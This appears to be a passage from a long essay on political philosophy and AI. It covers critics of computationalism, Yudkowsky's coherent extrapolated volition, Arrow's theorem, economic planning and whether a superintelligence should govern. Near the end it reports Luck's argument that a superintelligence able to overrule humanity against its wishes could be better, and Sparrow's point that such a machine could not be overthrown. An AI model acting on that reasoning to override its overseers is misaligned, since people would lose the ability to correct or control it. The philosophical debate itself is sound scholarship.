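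David Golumbia, a literary scholar who had worked as a software designer, asked who benefits from such beliefs. In *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009) he used "computationalism" for the view that computation can explain most or all of human and social life. He argued that computers help nearly everyone who uses them, but help those who already run large organisations the most. For example, an employee can use a spreadsheet to keep her accounts, but her employer can use computers to monitor and rank ten thousand employees. Golumbia traced the outlook to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that reasoning was a kind of calculation and also defended an absolute sovereign.

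The picture of society as an information processor has also been used against central power. The economist Friedrich Hayek described prices in 1945 as "a system of telecommunications", and concluded that no central authority could collect the knowledge they carry. Kurzweil used the picture in much the same way when he praised the fax machine. But Golumbia's claim about who benefits doesn't depend on Hobbes. E-flux makes a similar point when it says that companies like Uber and Airbnb now calculate prices centrally, in real time, from their own databases. The owner of such a database can set prices even while believing in free markets.

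### Targets in place of laws

The French legal scholar Alain Supiot thinks a change of this kind has already happened in government. In *Governance by Numbers* (2015 in French), he argues that numerical targets are replacing laws. A law forbids certain acts and leaves people otherwise free, while a target keeps them adjusting their behavior in response to their scores, as a thermostat adjusts the heating. A driver who obeys the speed limit can go wherever she wants, but a courier whose app scores every delivery has to consider the score throughout each one.

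Supiot's examples include Soviet planning, the European Union's limits on government deficits and debt, and the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which ranked countries by how much their regulations favoured companies. The World Bank ended the reports in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data on several countries, including China. This supports Supiot's worry, because governments cared enough about their rank to make the figures worth altering.

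Supiot's contrast between laws and numbers is too sharp. Numbers can also protect people from their rulers. Voters can use unemployment figures to catch a minister lying, and an election is a count. The European deficit limits are in a treaty that national governments agreed to, and governments have often broken them. Self-government depends more on whether people can challenge a target and the way officials measure it.

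Shoshana Zuboff makes this charge against Pentland in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that in the society he describes, computation would replace the political life of the community as the basis of government. Those in power would observe behaviour, calculate the best outcome, and use social pressure to make people conform to it. She compares Pentland with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who thought a well-designed environment could produce good behaviour more reliably than appeals to freedom.

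Pentland could answer that his volunteers agreed to take part and that his data rights would let people leave. That is a fair reply about the experiments, but a weaker one about a whole city, where a resident who withholds her data still lives with the plans that officials base on everyone else's. Zuboff has less support for her suggestion that such power would work as well as its designers hope, because a successful exercise scheme among neighbours is little evidence that anyone can direct the behaviour of a nation.

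### Acting, making and calculating

Much of this criticism rests on a distinction Hannah Arendt drew in *The Human Condition* (1958) between making things and acting with other people. A carpenter has the table in mind before she starts, chooses her tools to suit it, and can compare the result with her plan. A person who acts in public has no such plan to check against. Other people respond in ways she didn't foresee, and she cannot take back what she has started. Arendt thought this was unavoidable because "men, not Man, live on the earth".

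Arendt argued that philosophers since Plato had disliked this uncertainty and had tried to turn politics into a kind of making, in which one person knows the plan and the others carry it out. Dubarle's two conditions for stable prediction fit her account well. If the public is ignorant or hands its decisions to a few, it stops acting in Arendt's sense, and its behaviour becomes easier to calculate. Arendt also worried that theories that reduce human behaviour to conditioning might become true even if they were false when first proposed, and Lanier's borrowers are a small example of this.

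One objection to Arendt's idea of politics is that it is too grand for a world in which governments mostly run hospitals and repair roads. She partly agreed, and was willing to leave part of government to calculation. At a conference in Toronto in 1972, she said that public debate is a sham where experts can work out the answer. She thought that everyone should have decent housing and that this needed no debate, but that whether to integrate the housing racially was a political question. Others at the conference doubted that anyone could separate the two so neatly. They had a point, since a city that spends more on housing has less to spend on something else.

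In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), Jürgen Habermas distinguished technical questions, which ask how to reach a given goal, from practical questions, which ask how people want to live together. Experts can answer technical questions without consulting anyone else, but people can settle practical questions only by giving one another reasons. Habermas argued that modern governments, which justified themselves by delivering growth and stability, presented practical questions as technical ones, so that the public seemed to have nothing left to discuss. He called this an ideology because it hides that somebody has chosen the goals.

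A central bank's decision on interest rates involves both kinds of question. Economists can estimate how much a rate rise will reduce employment and inflation, but those estimates can't determine how many job losses are worth accepting to lower inflation by another point. A bank that announces only "the correct rate" has made that judgment without disclosing it. Habermas still wanted experts involved, and in an earlier essay he had argued for a continuing exchange in which experts and politicians question each other and the public can follow and join in.

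A defender of calculation might reply that many disagreements about goals are disagreements about facts. People who disagree about a rate rise may differ only in how many jobs they think it will eliminate, and a better forecast could lead them to agree. This is often true, so better computers could reduce how much people disagree about. People would still have to decide what to do about the remaining disagreements.

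### Democracy as a way of solving problems

One reply to the critics comes from the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who defend democracy and describe it in the language of information. In *Cognitive Democracy* (2012), they argue that democracy solves complex problems better than markets or hierarchies do because it brings together people who see a problem differently.

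They give two reasons, in a passage that idiolect (2017) quotes. First, democracy involves a commitment to political equality, and they expect more equal democracies to be better at solving complex problems, all else being equal. Second, people in a democracy argue to win allies or attack opponents, which exposes them to each other's perspectives. Prices don't do this well. A builder can learn from prices that land is cheap, but not that the neighbours are afraid of floods. In a hierarchy, a junior official who knows about the floods may prefer not to contradict her boss, whereas a political opponent has every reason to bring them up.

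Shalizi took the idea further in a review of work by the classicist Josiah Ober on Athens. He suggested that the democratic process might be a "cognitive or computational device", able to produce new knowledge and options, "not just picking from a fixed menu". He relied on Scott Page's finding that a sufficiently diverse group of fairly unskilled people can do better than the best single expert if they can communicate and cooperate. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem behind this finding, arguing that it shows much less about real groups than its admirers believe. The case for having people with different knowledge argue with each other doesn't depend on the theorem, but without it the size of the benefit is uncertain.

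Farrell and Shalizi show that someone can believe societies process information without wanting a machine to take over politics. In their account, citizens do the processing by arguing with each other. A planner who replaced those arguments with a calculation based on last year's opinions would lose the objections and proposals that nobody had thought of yet. Farrell and Shalizi also don't insist that politics should always be studied in terms of information. Farrell (2012), introducing *Cognitive Democracy* to readers of the blog Crooked Timber, recommended the approach "for some purposes at least".

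Farrell and Shalizi's argument has a gap, because it compares democracy only with markets and hierarchies. If somebody built a machine that solved collective problems better than all three, which may or may not be possible, a defence based on problem-solving would favour the machine. Farrell and Shalizi need not rely on performance alone, however. Mindscape's *Henry Farrell on Democracy as a Problem-Solving Mechanism* presents their case as an addition to the view that democracy is just. Arendt and Habermas give reasons for democracy that do not depend on performance, though they do little to show that citizens who argue with one another will decide well.

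### Which texts the critique fits

The charge of treating society as a computing system hardly applies to Good, Vinge or Chalmers, whose arguments about machine intelligence don't require a theory of society. Nor does it apply to Wiener, who thought of society in terms of messages and, because of this, saw early how people might abuse the machines.

Lanier is right to criticise Kurzweil's method, because a history with six epochs and no place for politics encourages readers to think that politics hardly matters. Zuboff's stronger charge, that computation would replace political life, doesn't apply to Kurzweil, because he offers no plan for governing by computer. It applies better to Roco and Bainbridge, at least where they hope that a networked humanity will overcome political crises and where their contributors propose to predict and prevent harmful behaviour. It also applies to Pentland's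 ambitions for government, but not to his experiments or his proposals on data.

None of these advocates openly says that a machine should take over politics. Dubarle gave the fullest description of such a machine, as a warning. The critics have mostly found that the advocates' texts habitually treat disagreement as a fault in the system. Farrell and Shalizi use much of the same vocabulary but treat disagreement as the reason democracy works, so the habit comes from the advocates rather than from the idea that societies process information.

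## Could a machine compute what a society should do?

Yudkowsky (2004), who fears superintelligence more than most writers do, made the most careful proposal for a machine that works out what people want and acts on it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he assumed that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence and asked what goal its programmers should give it. He answered that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer, and had become more like the people they wish they were.

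### How coherent extrapolated volition works

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting his volition. A superintelligence would model every living person's mind and extrapolate from what each person wants now:

1. It adds knowledge, so Fred chooses box B.
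2. It lets people think for longer. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week.
3. It moves people towards who they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The machine then leaves the killing out of his volition.
4. It lets people develop together, by modelling how they would influence and argue with one another.
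5. It looks for coherence, acting where the extrapolated wishes support each other and leaving options open where they conflict or become unpredictable.

A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so coherence isn't the same as a majority. The machine would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely.

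People's wishes about the procedure itself also count, so its result could be to replace it. Yudkowsky saw the procedure as a starting point for finding out what arrangement humanity wants, which might be a constitution or a legislature. The procedure resembles a constitutional convention at which a machine predicts what the delegates would say.

### Why not hold a vote, or program in good values?

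Yudkowsky rejected a direct vote because people often vote for things they would not want if they understood them. He expected the machine to hand over to direct voting once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

He rejected using the programmers' own values because every generation has been wrong about something. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation on a website he contributed to, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to value glorious death in battle. In 2004 he had asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He wouldn't want them to install their own values, so he thought he shouldn't do so either.

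Yudkowsky would not add a bill of rights, because if he wrote down ten rights he expected to get at least three wrong. He admitted that without one, there was "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. His safeguard was a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the machine off before its final launch, but they could not steer it.

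After the launch, anyone could disagree with the machine, and Yudkowsky denied that it would have any moral authority over them. But he guessed that people would be harmed if the machine argued with them or showed them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Citizens would therefore find its decisions hard to contest, because they would have no stated reasons to rebut.

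### What Yudkowsky thought of it later

Yudkowsky declared his essay on coherent extrapolated volition obsolete before he had finished it, and in the final version he recast his rules about coherence as guesses about what people might choose later. Arbital recommends the idea only to developers who are extremely confident that they can make a superintelligence pursue a very complicated goal. It suggests that a project's first AI should do a limited task, and that coherent extrapolated volition might be an agreed goal for the second. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (last updated in May 2025), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, calls the idea "unworkable" for a first attempt because the machine would have to learn something too complicated to teach in one try. Yudkowsky came to treat the proposal as an ideal for people who had already survived the arrival of superintelligence.

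In 2023 he also conceded a mistake about bargaining. Arbital had suggested settling conflicts with Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which imaginary delegates for different views negotiate. In the original version, if the talks fail, each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what this does when a few people are malicious. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, failed talks are worth at most:

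0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A future worth nothing to them would be slightly better than that, so the 1% could demand everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator. A programmer would have chosen the rule for failed talks, a seemingly technical detail that could decide what happens to everyone.

### Three voters and no winner

Suppose the extrapolation works perfectly and well-informed people still disagree. Three voters have to choose between a clinic (A), a bridge (B) and a tax cut (C):

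| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B.

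The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered any procedure that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, no such procedure can meet all of his conditions, which are roughly these:

- **Social Ordering:** the result is a consistent ranking of all the options, without cycles.
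- **Unrestricted Domain:** the procedure works whatever coherent rankings people have.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- **Non-Dictatorship:** no single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives:** society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

A machine that could read minds would know more than rankings. Independence, as Arrow stated it, requires the procedure to ignore how strongly people feel, and a machine could drop that requirement by measuring what each option is worth to each person. Suppose it found these values:

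| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 13 |

The rankings are the same as before, but now B wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using this kind of information, such as measures of welfare that can be compared between people or measures of what people are able to do and be.

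But the total depends on one person's 10 being worth the same as another's. If voter 3 feels everything twice as intensely, her scores become 16, 0 and 20, and A wins with 26 points to B's 19. Nobody has much trouble seeing that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another, so Arrow seems too sceptical in doubting that such comparisons mean anything. Close decisions, however, require an exact way to convert one person's scores into another's, and easy cases like this don't provide it.

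A brain scan might measure the intensity of pleasure, but choosing to count pleasure is already a moral decision. In Arbital's example, it would be unhelpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni pizza on the grounds that it would taste best to her.

Coherent extrapolated volition has two other ways around the theorem. One is that learning and reflection might make people's rankings similar enough to eliminate cycles, so the procedure wouldn't need to handle every possible set of rankings. For example, if everyone judges a budget only by how close it is to their preferred level of spending, majority voting can't produce a cycle. Yudkowsky expected learning and reflection to reduce many disagreements because those disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or reasoning.

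The machine could also act only where people agree, without producing a complete social ranking. According to Arbital, it would probably protect people from extermination but not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. Not interfering works for pizza because everyone can choose their own topping, but it works badly for a border or an abortion law because the existing rule stays in force over people who reject it.

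Arrow's theorem counts against the idea that there is always a popular will for a good enough machine to find. In the example of the clinic, the bridge and the tax cut, the rankings don't contain an answer, so a machine that gave one would have added a judgment that wasn't in them. The theorem is not a reason to prefer parliaments to machines, because parliaments also have to turn many rankings into one decision.

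### Can anyone plan an economy?

Even when people agree on goals, a planner needs to know how to reach them. Hayek doubted that any central authority could collect the knowledge that prices carry. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he explained that this knowledge is scattered among many people. One person knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and another knows that a machine is standing idle. Such facts may be out of date by the time they reach a central office, but prices respond sooner. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

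A planner could have all this knowledge and still be unable to do the sums. The anarchist think tank C4SS observes that people often conflate the two problems. The mathematics of the second goes back to Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who was asked in 1939 to help plan plywood production. His method, linear programming, solves problems of this form:

maximise v · y, subject to C y ≤ x

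Here y lists how much of each good to make, v gives the value of one unit of each, C gives the resources each unit uses, and x lists the resources available.

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take to compute a plan for a whole economy. The best general guarantee for the methods he considered was that the work grows in proportion to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε), where n is the number of variables, m the number of constraints and ε the error the planner will accept. If constraints increase along with variables, the work grows as n^3.5. Accepting a rougher plan saves little computation, because the work depends only on the logarithm of 1/ε.

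The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 locations, the problem has 12 billion variables. The computing time grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so one second becomes roughly a thousand years.

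Finishing the plan within a year would require computers a thousand times faster, which takes ten doublings of speed. Finishing it in a second would take 35 doublings, or about half a century if speed doubles every 18 months. If planners needed a million versions of each product instead of a thousand, to cover dates as well as places, finishing in a second would take 70 doublings, or about a century.

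Better methods also help. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a roughly 43-million-fold improvement from hardware and software together. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose number of steps grows roughly as n^2.37. Judged by that growth rate alone, Shalizi's thousand years would shrink to about five months, but the method relies on matrix-multiplication techniques too cumbersome for practical use.

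In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) replied to his critics that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle". A defence of democracy should therefore not rely much on the thousand years.

Some of his other difficulties would be harder to remove. Linear programming assumes that a planner can scale any activity up or down smoothly. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether the plane is full or nearly empty, and half a flight is useless. No one knows an efficient general method for solving problems with fixed costs like these, although planners often find good approximations.

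People also lie to planners. A factory manager may hide spare capacity to avoid a higher target next year. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with this, but that is a little too strong, since economists can design auctions in which bidders do best by bidding honestly. A superintelligence that could read brains would not need honest reports and would also solve much of Hayek's problem, but it would have to monitor everyone.

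None of this determines what the planner should put in v, which represents how many towels society would give up for one more winter coat. Kantorovich avoided the question by taking the proportions of different goods as given, which left someone else to choose them. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott argued in 1990 that planning was computationally feasible, and Shalizi answered that Cockshott had only shown how to add up the resources a plan requires once someone has decided what to make.

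Markets don't avoid the question either, because they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money. *Linear Programming Will Save Us From the Invisible Hand* (2012) quotes Shalizi as writing that "the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor". A machine could try to obtain v by extrapolating everyone's volition, but it would then need an exchange rate between people, as it did for the three voters.

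### Innerarity on goals that politics creates

The Spanish political philosopher Daniel Innerarity thinks that even asking a machine to compute what a society should do misunderstands politics. His 2023 article "The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy" argues that machines are good at solving well-defined problems, whereas political problems are ill-defined and people settle their goals in the course of politics. He concludes that AI can't do some of what politics requires, not merely that it shouldn't, and so a takeover is unlikely.

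If a society treats drug addiction as a crime, for example, success means fewer dealers and more convictions. If it treats addiction as an illness, success means fewer deaths, and convictions may be a sign of failure. As with the central bank's interest rate, data can inform the choice between these measures but can't determine it.

Innerarity developed the argument in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), where he attacks what he calls a "democracy of recommendations". Such a system would infer what people "really" want in politics from their digital traces, as online shops do with customers. In the UOC interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he objects that what people want "depends on what they say they want, not on what we infer". Someone who watches trash television every night may still vote to fund an opera house,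 so inferring her politics from her viewing alone would give the wrong result.

This is a strong objection to governing by recommendation, but Yudkowsky anticipated part of it. His machine would also account for which of her desires she wants to count. It would model people arguing and changing their minds together, so it could in principle predict the goals that politics would produce.

That reply leaves two difficulties. The first is that a speech or a scandal can decide a political argument, so a good model would often predict several possible endings, and choosing one would be a political act. Yudkowsky proposed waiting for people to decide, which in these cases concedes Innerarity's point. The second is that a model accurate enough to predict how people would argue might contain conscious people. Yudkowsky took this seriously and worried that avoiding it could bias the results.

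Innerarity is less convincing about what machines lack. In the interview he says the fundamental difference is common sense, the ability to fill gaps in incomplete information, and that "everything has to be spelled out" for machines. This described older software well, but AI systems now carry out research tasks from instructions that leave most details unstated, and they often fill the gaps sensibly.

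His example is a Dutch case in which an algorithm treated mistakes by migrants with poor Dutch as fraud. He thinks a human would have understood the situation immediately. If he means the childcare benefits scandal, people did worse than he suggests, because officials handled the flagged cases and pursued innocent families for years.

### What greater intelligence would not remove

Defenders of machine government can reply to much of this by pointing to progress. Claims that a machine can't plan an economy or understand a vague request apply only to the machines of their time, and later machines have often proved such claims wrong. Computing will keep getting cheaper. Sensors and databases already record many of the facts that Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know.

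Progress may be slower than it looks, because the economy grows more complicated as computers improve. Planners would also have to account for firms and citizens using the same computers to outguess them. These are reasons to expect delay, but they don't show that the task is impossible.

Other obstacles would remain however intelligent the machine became. It could not satisfy all of Arrow's conditions at once, so somebody would have to decide which to give up. It also could not discover a choice that people had not yet made. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* argues that a calculation of outcomes requires "certainty and consensus on how one values the different outcomes". Its example is a robot babysitter deciding whether a child may climb a tree. Even if the robot knew the exact risk of a fall, it could not work out from that how much risk a good childhood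 should contain.

The essay directs this at an earlier definition of friendliness, which listed harms for a machine to avoid. Coherent extrapolated volition instead refers such questions to people, but it still has to specify which people. Arbital's page chooses everyone now alive, on the grounds that rival groups could agree on such a simple boundary. A commenter on the page suggests alternatives: every human who has ever lived, every creature with a mind that could plausibly be extrapolated, or people in proportion to their present influence. The machine can't settle this by asking everyone, because it would first have to know whom to ask. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that even the decision "to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

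Human governments face these choices too, and often make them badly or without noticing. A superintelligence might choose more wisely, but that wouldn't settle whether it had any right to rule.

A defender could also deny that these are choices. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone decides, a superintelligence might discover the correct weights as a physicist discovers the mass of the electron. Yudkowsky allowed for this, arguing that if some moral argument would persuade everyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would find it without special instructions. He thought such an argument unlikely, and philosophers have not yet produced one. Even if a machine did find the truth, people would need some way to distinguish that machine from one whose programmers had mistaken their own opinions for the truth.

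## Would people govern themselves under a benevolent superintelligence?

If a superintelligence ended poverty, kept the peace and made far fewer mistakes than any human government, some people would be content to be ruled by it. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Several philosophers think people would still have lost something important, though they disagree about what.

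### Knowing best and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing what a government should do does not give anyone the right to govern. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy and answers it by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares rulers with doctors. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

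Estlund thinks expertise can't be that basis, because people reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If those who know the truth should rule, then followers of the true religion should rule everyone else, including people who honestly believe in a different one. He requires that a justification for power be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Views such as the belief that one race may rule another don't qualify, but many views that are merely mistaken do.

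Estlund still cares how good the decisions are. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, but nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because jury trials are fairly good at finding the truth and all reasonable people can accept them. He thinks democratic laws bind people for the same reasons.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more power over policy, debated this with Estlund on the website Cato Unbound in 2006. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund had chosen a test of legitimacy that only democracy could pass. But Estlund had allowed in *On Bosses* that some bosses are legitimate, so a ruler other than the majority could in principle pass the test.

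A superintelligence might be a ruler whose expertise all reasonable people could accept. People distrust human experts partly because experts may share the biases of their class or education. If a machine had cured cancer and predicted every recession for thirty years, reasonable people might stop doubting that it knew best about medicine and the economy. Estlund recommends the most accurate decision procedure that all reasonable people can accept, and that could then be rule by the machine. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objected in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that Estlund's argument does not rule out every kind of government by the knowledgeable.

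Estlund's best answer is that political decisions are usually moral decisions too. Curing cancer does not show that a machine can correctly weigh an old patient's life against a young one's. Reasonable people would probably still disagree about that, and the machine's claim to moral expertise would then fail his test even if it were true.

Daniel Viehoff raises a different objection to rule by experts in *Authority and Expertise* (2016), arguing that obeying an expert helps people only if they can identify the expert and follow her instructions more reliably than they could judge the matter themselves. A superintelligence could give very clear instructions, but people would still have to work out whether to trust it. They could look at its record, though Rost (2026) warns in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a machine far cleverer than its subjects could shape the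 statistics they use to judge it. Some failures, such as hunger, would still be hard to hide because people would feel them directly.

### Danaher on governments nobody understands

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), adapted Estlund's argument to algorithms. He was writing about ordinary government software, such as programs that choose whose taxes to audit, and he thought both good results and good procedures contribute to legitimacy. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

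1. Legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The system wastes less and fills orders faster, but the workers can't find anything without it. They know what the system is for, but nobody could keep track of how it works. He fears that governments will adopt such systems one at a time, each for a good reason, until citizens are in the same position as the workers.

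Danaher says citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax program uses to pick out likely cheats, not just know that it does so. This is a demanding standard, since few people could list the factors a human tax inspector uses. Danaher accepts that citizens already rely on experts, but he sees this as a compromise that people should improve on if they can.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't inspect because they lack the tools, which researchers may be able to fix, from reasoning that no human mind could follow. People may still be able to check the answer in the second case. Most people would struggle to find the factors of 1,000,001, but anyone can multiply 101 by 9,901 to confirm them. Political decisions can rarely be checked this way. A machine that recommends a new pension system can't prove in advance that people will be glad of it in forty years.

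Danaher doubts that governments should give up algorithms, because they can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss, and careful designers might make them less biased than officials. He considers four ways of keeping these benefits without losing legitimacy and finds problems with each.

The first is human review. A 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated processing. But a reviewer can't check a process that no human understands. If only specialists understand a process, citizens must trust them, which brings back Estlund's problem.

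The second is cognitive enhancement, which Danaher himself proposed in 2013. Drugs or implants might bring everyone up to the level of today's cleverest people, or slightly beyond. That would make citizens less dependent on human experts, but it would hardly help them follow a system that combines billions of pieces of data. The third is to let citizens record officials as officials record them. This gives people evidence of what officials did, but it doesn't help them understand the algorithm behind it.

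The fourth is partnership with machines, which makes merging a possible cure for lost self-government. Everyone could have a personal AI system that explains the other systems. Danaher's evidence against this comes from chess. Teams of people and computers were then playing better than either did alone, but the strongest human players were often poor partners because they kept second-guessing the computer. If the best partners defer, partnership may reduce citizens to taking advice, and they would also depend on whoever designed the adviser.

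Clark and Chalmers might reply that the adviser could become part of the citizen's own mind, as Otto's notebook became part of his. Danaher answers that someone who uses a calculator doesn't consciously understand the steps it performs. He thinks taking part in public decisions requires conscious understanding.

A closer merger, in which people replaced their brains with artificial parts or uploaded themselves, might let them understand the systems that govern them. Danaher finds this speculative and doubts that it would preserve the participation it was meant to save. To gain that understanding, people might have to join their minds to those systems and to one another. It is unclear whether they would still be the separate individuals for whom participation was demanded.

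This is a strong objection to the most extreme kind of merging. It doesn't address the possibility of people far more intelligent than anyone today who remain separate from each other, although no existing implant brings that closer. Danaher prefers to combine review with enhancement, so that the law would permit only algorithms that enhanced citizens could understand. If voters would accept somewhat worse results, a legislature could do something similar without enhancing anyone, by permitting only systems that a specialist can explain to a jury.

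### Pettit and Sparrow on kindly masters

Even a machine that explained itself perfectly might still be a master. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive the republican idea of freedom, which is unrelated to the American party. In this view, people are free when they are independent of other people's power. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts this with what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants. A slave whose master never interferes has plenty of negative liberty but is not free in the republican sense, because he is still under the master's power.

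According to Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A law against theft interferes with everybody, but it need not dominate them if citizens can challenge it and the government has to respond. Even a well-intentioned power therefore dominates people if they cannot contest it effectively.

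Pettit also proposed an "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, because none of them depends on another's goodwill. A tenant who laughs at all her landlord's jokes for fear of eviction fails the test, even if he would never evict her.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied these ideas to superintelligence. He started from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Many researchers respond by trying to ensure that the machines will be friendly. Sparrow thinks this overlooks what is wrong with being a pet, which is that even a well-treated pet runs and plays only as long as its owner allows.

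A defender of friendly AI could say that the machine would interfere only for our own good. Sparrow replies that a dictator who does this is still a dictator. The machine might instead ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop rulers whose reasons fail, by overthrowing them as a last resort. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

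Sparrow says that even if its makers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, people would still depend on what it wanted, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would also fail the eyeball test, and might try to please the machine as dogs try to please their owners. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop the research that leads to it. He regards the prospect of living as pets as "threat rather than promise", though he allows that people might sometimes have good reason to accept it.

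*The Veto Variable* (2026) compares Pettit's view that a power can take away people's freedom even if nobody uses it with a famous example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the example, a man makes a choice, unaware that somebody would have forced him to make it if he had wavered. Frankfurt thinks the man is fully responsible for what he does, which raises the question of why an unused power should matter to freedom. The paper answers that it depends on why the power goes unused. A woman has some protection if the police stay out of her house because a court would punish them for entering, but if they stay out only because they like her, she has none once they change their minds.

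### Luck's reply from God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, set out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want no friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. Therefore, we should want no friendly superintelligence to exist.

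Two further premises support the third:

5. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want nothing to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
6. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being. Sparrow's reasons seem to apply just as well. God's goodness gives people no control over him, they could not overthrow him, and they could hardly meet him as equals. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument about AI should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to find this conclusion hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God.

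He thinks the first premise is the one to give up. People should want as much freedom as is compatible with a good ruler stepping in when that is right. He imagines a future in which humanity has grown decadent and plans to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. A superintelligence could stop this only if it had the power to overrule people. Such a machine would dominate humanity, but the future with it would clearly be better. Parents dominate their children too, and few people think children would be better off without that.

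Some people accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for instance, has written that he hopes there is no God. God is also perfectly good by definition, whereas people would have only evidence that a machine was good, much of it from the company that built it. Luck admits that he isn't confident a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

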